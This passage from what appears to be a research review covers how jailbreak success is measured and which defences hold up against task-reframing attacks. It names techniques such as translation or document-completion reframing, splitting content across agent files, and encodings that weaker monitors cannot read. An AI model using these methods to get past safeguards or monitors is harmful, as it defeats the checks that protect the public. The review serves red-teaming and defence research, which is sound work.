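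*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges, including StrongREJECT, on two sets of responses that people had labelled. One set contained 330 responses with no explicit refusals, from attacks that included the past tense and code completion. People counted only 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each one. It agreed with the human labels 95.2% of the time and wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes.

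The judge from JailbreakBench agreed with people on 85.5% of the same responses, but about a third of the successes it reported were wrong. Mu's figures imply that it reported about 85 successes, fairly close to the true 73, because the successes it missed partly offset the false ones. An overall rate can therefore look right even when many individual labels are wrong.

A judge that is accurate in one study may not be accurate in another. The HarmBench judge was 88.3% accurate on Mu's other set of responses, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that its accuracy could be as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct harmful requests. A judge that works well on ordinary answers also may not work on the labels, corrections or half-filled tables that a new task format may produce.

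### When the task changes the content

A reframed task can produce a response that is on topic but useless. For example, if asked to repair a recipe, the bread assistant might comment only on its spelling. A judge that rates usefulness against the original question should reject this response, but a search for refusal phrases would count it as a success.

Rating a response's usefulness doesn't show whether the harmful content came from the assistant or the user. If the assistant translates a Welsh sourdough recipe, the translation would get a high StrongREJECT score as an answer to "How do I bake sourdough?" because it is specific and convincing, even though the assistant added nothing to the recipe. Mu describes all six judges as comparing the response with the original question. One of them, JailbreakRadar, requires the response to add something substantial beyond the prompt, but a judge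 can apply that rule only if it is given the prompt containing the Welsh recipe.

To score a task-reframing attack, a judge needs the original question, the full reframed prompt and the response. The red-teamer can then report the details that the response repeats from the prompt separately from those the model added.

### Accuracy lost under a jailbreak

A model can stop refusing and still give a poor answer. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreak methods to Dolphin, a model with no safety training. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

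Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers made models refuse harmless subjects with checkable answers, much like the bread assistant. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or biology questions, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak to 1,000 questions on each subject. They defined the loss as

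jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model did not refuse. If the bread assistant originally gave the right oven temperature for 90% of loaves, but gives it in only 45% of its answers when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

Some jailbreaks barely reduced the models' accuracy, while the worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. Retraining the models to answer again restored most of their accuracy, so learning to refuse had not destroyed their ability to answer correctly.

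In another test, the researchers reworded math problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training would make it refuse. Some jailbreaks got past more than 99% of these refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The odd wording alone might have confused the model, so the researchers also wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

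Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones. That finding is now out of date, because Zhu and colleagues have since measured much smaller losses in the most capable Claude models. They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. One automated attack reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2% at its maximum reasoning setting. In preliminary tests on an agent task, however, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so the losses may be larger on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

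### One attempt or many

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. A bread assistant that gives away a recipe once in 50 tries would therefore give one to most people who asked 100 times.

Published comparisons sometimes overlook how many attempts each method gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which two methods had success rates of 89% and 31% on the same Llama 2 model, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. In their own test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its wording highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different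 judge.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 unaltered requests 100 times each at an ordinary setting. On a single try, the success rate against Llama 2 was zero by all three measures. After 100 tries, it was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model, while the researchers, reading informally, put it at about 42%. A red-teamer who tries a new task shape 100 times should therefore compare the result with 100 tries of the same request made directly.

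Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If it does this for 1% of failures, and its errors are independent, 50 failed attempts have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false success.

The formula applies to one request at a time, so using an average p for a whole set can mislead. Suppose half of the bread requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts at each request, only about 49% of the requests will have produced a recipe, compared with the 87% that the formula gives for p = 2%.

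*Escaping Alignment* studied how jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts on requests of differing difficulty. Its largest tests tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests on two Qwen models. Earlier work had described the share of requests with no successful jailbreak after N attempts as a power law, proportional to N^(−ν) with ν fixed. But on the smaller Qwen model, ν rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after hundreds of attempts.

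If all the requests were equally difficult, the unbroken share would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. In practice, attacks break the easy requests first and leave the harder ones, so the share shrinks more slowly. For ν to stay fixed, the set would need enough extremely difficult requests to keep slowing the decline, and the distribution fitted in *Escaping Alignment* has too few of them. The paper's model, fitted to the first 100 attempts on the larger Qwen model, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the power law was off by a factor of about 2.

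A test set also has a hardest request. Once nearly all the others have succeeded, the curve depends on that one request and starts to fall exponentially. If the hardest request succeeds with probability p_min per attempt, this happens after roughly 1 / p_min attempts. Adding one very difficult bread request to the set could therefore change the end of the curve even if the assistant stayed the same.

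The curve also depends on the judge. On the smaller Qwen model, one judge flagged 4.4% of about 12 million responses, while a stricter one flagged 0.3%. The hardest request began to dominate the curve after about 100 attempts under the first judge, but only after more than 10,000 under the second. When people checked a sample, they found that 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the second's. For the 20 hardest requests, they confirmed only 2 of 97 responses that the first judge alone had flagged, so much of the apparent success on those requests was judge error.

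These experiments added random noise to a request or scrambled its letters. *Escaping Alignment* did not test variations that change a request's meaning, so its curve may not apply when a red-teamer keeps trying new tasks.

### Comparing rates from different studies

Differences in how jailbreaks are tested can reverse their ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first measured success rates of 64% for repeated rewording and 32% for a fictional scenario. When they limited both to five responses per request, the rate for rewording fell to 16% and the rate for the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches for a good rewording, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

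Much of the evidence on judges comes from testing them on responses from old models. Mu's labelled responses came from models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. We can't tell from them how well the same judges would handle the safe completions that OpenAI now trains its models to give, which discuss a subject but leave out the dangerous details.

Public test sets also become less informative as developers learn about them. Souly and colleagues found that a published attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o, and suggested that developers may have trained newer models against it. Addepalli and colleagues suspected that models had also been trained on the requests in JailbreakBench. Such training could exaggerate the effect of task reframing. If a developer has trained the bread assistant on the questions in a public set, the assistant will refuse them unusually often when asked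 directly, and any reframed version will look more effective by comparison. Red-teamers can check for this by writing new requests.

Some test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests, and models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Ten of the requests were about political activities. The researchers judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two would clearly comply with it, and that the other seven were borderline.

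Finally, a test may cover the model alone or the whole product, including its safeguard classifiers. Zhu and colleagues applied their jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and ran the exchanges through a classifier that Anthropic uses on its deployed models. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past it, but the automated attack that had reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy so little got past it 92% to 100% of the time. A high success rate against an unprotected model may therefore be a poor guide to what users of the product can obtain.

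### What a report on a new task shape should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a success rate is meant to measure and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add a detailed checklist of settings and records. Applied to task reframing, their advice suggests that a report should give:

- the definition of success, and whether the rate counts attempts or requests
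- the model version, test date, settings and system prompt, and whether safeguard classifiers were on
- where the requests came from, and whether they were public before the model's release
- results for direct requests with the same number of attempts, and for a harmless version of the new task
- the total number of attempts, including task shapes that failed and any prompts discarded along the way
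- the judge's error rates on a hand-labelled sample of responses to the new task
- how often the model added harmful details that were missing from the user's text
- how much the results varied when the researchers repeated the whole experiment

A success rate measured on a small test set is very uncertain, even if the judge makes no mistakes. If the bread assistant adds a missing oven temperature for 10 of 50 recipes, the measured rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Souly and colleagues calculate that with their full set of 313 requests, an average score can be estimated to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence.

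## Which defences carry over to task shapes nobody has tried?

A low attack success rate means that a defence stopped most of the attacks in one test. To estimate how well it would handle an untried task shape, a tester can leave one shape out of the defence's training and then attack the model with that shape.

Suppose the developer of the bread assistant trains it to refuse recipes in translation, classification and debugging tasks, but not in half-finished documents. The tester then asks it to complete a half-finished recipe. If the gain on a task shape is the number of percentage points by which the defence lowers the attack success rate, then

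carry-over = gain on the left-out shape / average gain on the trained shapes

A defence that lowers the rate from 60% to 10% on the trained shapes, but only from 60% to 50% on the left-out one, has a carry-over of 10/50, or 0.2. The tester also needs harmless half-finished documents, such as ones about soup, to check that the assistant has not learned to refuse all half-finished documents.

Jan and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave Llama 3.1 safety examples containing only text requests, which helped with classification but not with translation. A defence can evidently carry over to one task shape but not another, so a tester should omit each shape in turn from the safety examples.

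### Training on failures that testers have found

The most direct defence is to add each newly found jailbreak to the safety training. Retraining on past-tense requests worked on past-tense requests about new subjects, but not on other kinds of request. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play was similarly narrow. In tests by Chua and colleagues, ordinary refusal training made two models much better at refusing reworded requests but worse at refusing code-completion tasks.

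Some developers fail to fix even jailbreaks that are already public. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend turning each jailbreak that red-teamers find into a reusable template and testing combinations of attacks as well as single ones. This should give a developer more varied training examples. The templates would still come from known attacks, so they would not replace a test on a task shape left out of training.

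### Teaching the same response to both versions

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered request as it would to the plain one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. The teacher stays fixed and reads the direct request, which it already refuses. The student reads a jailbreak version of the same request and writes a response. For each token of that response, the method calculates

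δ = log(student's probability of the token) − log(teacher's probability of the token)

Training lowers the average of δ. If the student starts to list flour and yeast, the teacher, which was given only "How do I bake sourdough?", assigns those words a low probability. δ is then large, so training makes the student less likely to write them. The method is "on-policy" because the student writes new responses at every step. In an older form of consistency training, the teacher writes its refusals once and the student learns to copy them.

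Han and colleagues trained three small models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Copying fixed refusals | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% |

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. The attackers succeeded on an average of 97% of held-out requests against the undefended models and on close to none after on-policy training. The paper gives conflicting figures for the older method. The method defended 87% of requests according to the abstract, but the attacker succeeded on 87% according to the introduction and on about 5% according to the results section. The advantage of on-policy training over the older method under this attack is therefore uncertain.

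The side effects differ more clearly. After learning to copy refusals, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three tests of general ability and refused many more harmless requests. On-policy training preserved much more of the model's ability, but it takes more computing power because the student must write new responses throughout training and the teacher must score them.

The test requests covered new subjects but had the same format as the training requests, so the main results do not show whether the defence carries over to a new task shape. The trained attacker could look for other ways of asking, but its only reward was for success, so it may have settled on familiar methods, as other automated searches have.

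In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues taught models to warn users about hazards, such as giving whole cherry tomatoes to a toddler, and tested them on kinds of hazard left out of the training. On-policy training did better than copying on two of the three models and about as well on the third. This is evidence that the training carries over to new subjects, but the task was still to answer a user's question, so the experiment did not test new task shapes.

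Consistency training assumes that both versions of a request deserve the same response, which may not be true of task reframing as it is of ordinary jailbreaks. If sourdough stands in for a harmful topic, OpenAI's rule on user-supplied content means a model should refuse "How do I bake sourdough?" but carry out "translate this Welsh recipe". Pairing these two requests in training would teach the model to break that rule. Pairing the direct question with a request to complete a half-finished recipe makes more sense, since the assistant would have to supply the content itself in both cases.

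### Rewriting the request first

Broomfield and colleagues proposed a guardrail that converts an unusual input into a form that is easier to judge, then checks whether it is safe. They report that the guardrail made models refuse significantly more harmful inputs without over-refusing harmless ones.

Rewriting each prompt as a plain request before judging it should, in principle, carry over well. The judge receives only plain requests, which safety training covers best, so nobody has to collect refusals for every possible form. But the rewriter still has to interpret the new form correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its December 2025 report that an attacker may converse with a strong model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. A weak rewriter would have the same problem.

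Broomfield and colleagues designed the guardrail for requests that have been restructured without changing their meaning, but task reframing can change the request itself. After the rewriter puts it into plain English, "translate this recipe" is still a request for a translation, and a recipe app with an empty data file is still a request to finish an app. To catch these, the rewriter would have to predict what the finished work would contain ("the user will receive a sourdough recipe"), which is much harder than rewording the request.

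### Reasoning about a written policy

A rule against giving bread recipes applies equally to questions, tables and translations, so a model that knows the rule and checks each request against it could refuse in a task shape it has never seen. This is the idea behind OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported strong generalisation, yet the past-tense attack still worked on most requests to its o1 models. Timm and colleagues observe that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because it has more chance to notice that a request is suspicious. But they still found many working jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest reasoning settings. Neither result isolates the effect of a written policy, because outsiders do not know how SpaceXAI and Google train those models to reason.

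Work on self-jailbreaking showed that a model can also find an excuse to comply in its own reasoning. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that developers have a separate monitor read the reasoning. They expect this to help most when the final answer is in code or another language, because the reasoning may reveal things that are hard to see in the answer. An attacker also has less influence over the form of a model's private reasoning, since developers don't have to train it to follow users' style instructions.

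### Judging the output instead of the request

A user can ask for a sourdough recipe in many ways, but any usable recipe contains much the same ingredients, quantities and steps. A judge that reads the response only has to recognise those, whatever kind of task produced them, so it should be less sensitive to task shape than a judge that reads the request.

OpenAI's safe-completion training scores what the model wrote, not how alarming the request looked. But the reward affects the model only through the prompts used in training, which may be why GPT-5.2 still failed on most of the programming jobs that Wu and colleagues designed. A separate classifier that checks every response does not depend on the model detecting the danger.

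Output checks still depend somewhat on the task, because the task determines the output's format. A classifier trained on paragraphs of advice may not recognise the same instructions written as rows in a data file. Timm and colleagues say that filters should be able to read structured data, common encodings and text inside images.

Splitting up the content causes a more serious problem. The bread assistant, working as an agent on the recipe app, might save the ingredients in one file, the oven temperature in a second and the timings in a third. A classifier that checks each file separately then gets only harmless fragments. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful request over several messages. For an agent, the filter would also have to check the saved files together, preferably before the agent sends them anywhere.

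Output checks also fail when the same text is acceptable in one use and harmful in another, as with hateful posts written to train a moderation filter. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell the two uses apart, however well it is trained. The developer has to use other information, such as who the user is and what the account has done before, or accept either blocking some acceptable uses or allowing some harmful ones.

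When the user supplies the content, a classifier that reads both the input and the response could block only the details that the model added. This would enforce OpenAI's rule more closely than checking the response alone, but it would miss some harmful uses of a faithful translation.

### Safeguard classifiers and layers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it began using with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, screen exchanges for forbidden content while the model is running. Zhang and colleagues list them as effective against attacks based on either competing objectives or mismatched generalisation, but expensive to train and dependent on examples of jailbreaks. Because classifiers depend on examples, the left-out-shape test applies to them as well as to models. Llama Guard 3, for instance, missed nearly all the requests that Berezin and colleagues rewrote as the most effective kind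 of puzzle.

Timm and colleagues recommend adding monitors trained on a model's internal activations, and cite Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers++ in support. They argue that such monitors can be harder to evade than text filters because they track the model's internal representation of what it is writing, which is harder for an attacker to disguise than the words themselves.

Developers usually combine several of these defences. If three layers miss an attack with probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃, and their errors are independent, the chance that the attack gets past all three is

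m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Suppose three layers of defence each miss 10% of direct requests for bread recipes. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1%. If each misses 80% of requests reframed as an unfamiliar task, together they miss 51%. Layers trained on the same examples might miss the same requests, and the combined figure could then approach 80%. Another layer therefore helps most when it checks something different, such as the response or the model's internal activity, and was trained on different data.

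AISI credits layered defences with much of the recent progress, but attackers can still defeat them. One automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested usually got past a classifier that Anthropic deploys. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produced jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

### Detectors that read hidden states

Zhang and colleagues designed a detector, MTK, that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It compares a new prompt with a reference bank of ordinary harmless and plainly harmful prompts. At each layer of the model, it finds the harmless prompts whose hidden states are closest to the new prompt's and counts how many harmful prompts are closer still. A second program learns what the sequence of counts across layers looks like for harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose sequence looks unusual.

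A detector like this could in theory flag any new task shape that disturbs the usual sequence. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks of Llama 2 while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. It still caught 85% on another model, Vicuna, when the attacker knew how it worked and tried to evade it.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested MTK and three other hidden-state detectors on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 12 families of attack. When they set MTK's alarm threshold to flag 5% of a tidy collection of written instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. After they reset the threshold using real prompts, MTK's average detection rate across the 12 families was between 55% and 74%, depending on the model.

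AUROC, which the paper's title refers to, is a common summary of a detector's accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MTK scored 0.942 on one family of attacks on Llama 2, but caught only 11% of those attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a looser threshold that flagged 7.6%, it caught all of them. The high AUROC was accurate, but it did not reflect the failure at the stricter threshold, which a developer might use.

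A stricter limit on false alarms made the results much worse. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, no hidden-state detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. The best result came from a simple linear probe trained only on plainly harmful and harmless prompts, so all 12 attack families were new to it. It did well on prompts like those in its training data but missed many of the attacks. This is close to a left-out test, though for kinds of attack rather than task shapes specifically.

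Tehabsim and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a detector examples of an attack it had missed. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts in MTK's reference bank with examples of one attack family, which adds a string of characters to a request. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. The table shows average detection rates, with the threshold reset each time to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

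| Model | Target family, control | Target family, examples added | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The examples nearly always helped the detector catch the attack they came from, but on three of the four models it became worse at catching other attack families. On Mistral, the examples did not help at all, and detection of the other families fell by more than three-quarters. A developer who added examples of bread recipes in translation tasks and retested only on translation could miss a new weakness in completion tasks.

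These results come from old, small models and from attackers who did not try to evade the detectors. Evasion would probably have lowered the detection rates further. A missed attack does not always produce harm, however. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found only three that contained material somebody could act on.

### How current systems stand

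In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison by Timm and colleagues of four leading models, tested through their developers' interfaces with the developers' safeguards in place. The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 on the advice of an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on 360 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas.

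| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyberattack category alone. These costs are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices.

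The automated judges agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample of 600 responses. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the test probably undercounts jailbreaks. These errors are far too small to explain the difference between the two pairs of models.

Many jailbreaks may exist even if a random test finds none. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about 0.3% of all possible attacks could still work, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them could work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol without contradicting the result of zero.

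FAR.AI's attacks included some reframed tasks, such as completing documents and code. But most of the techniques came from public sources, and the developers may have trained their models and classifiers on them. FAR.AI adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts, so the test measured whether a defence carries over to new wording, but not to a kind of task that the developers had never considered. The test covered neither agents nor attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

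GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in this test, but it never refused when it controlled a real robot in the study by Sun and colleagues. Wu and colleagues recorded Claude Fable 5 producing harmful content during programming jobs. These failures involved different kinds of harm from those in this test, and the companies may have weaker safeguards for them.

Progress in defending one subject does not guarantee progress in the others. Expert-designed attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subject areas, they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

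AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours. AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of AISI's red team gives a similar contrast between subjects, with five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

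Defences against requests for hacking advice may have improved since then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May, Davies's team took about six hours to get such advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. AISI's results do not conflict with FAR.AI's, because AISI's experts could invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's test used a fixed set.

More recent models still fail occasionally. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69% chance of at least one success against the first model and a 25% chance against the second. Developers can reduce that risk by suspending accounts that keep trying,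 but tests of single attempts do not measure the effect of suspensions.

Greater capability alone does not make a model resistant to attack. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its robustness, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. It concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI.

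### What the protection costs

A defence that refuses every unfamiliar task would pass a test on left-out task shapes but make the model useless for unfamiliar work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this by testing models on harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Applying the index to task reframing would also require harmless requests in the same task shapes as the harmful ones, because a model might answer questions about soup but refuse to complete a table about it.

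Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that catches 41.6% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests would stop 416 attacks and block about 9,990 legitimate requests. Only 4% of its alarms would be correct. The same detector could be worthwhile if the developer sent flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them, since users would notice only a delay.

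The balance also depends on the subject. AISI notes that misuse is easier to prevent where the information has few legitimate uses. A strict classifier for instructions on spreading a pathogen will inconvenience a few specialists, but an equally strict one for hateful language would obstruct many more people, including moderators and translators. SafeRedirect's instruction to let a job fail can also obstruct legitimate users.

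Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out areas such as data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also excludes many of the cases where a defence against task reframing is most likely to block legitimate work.
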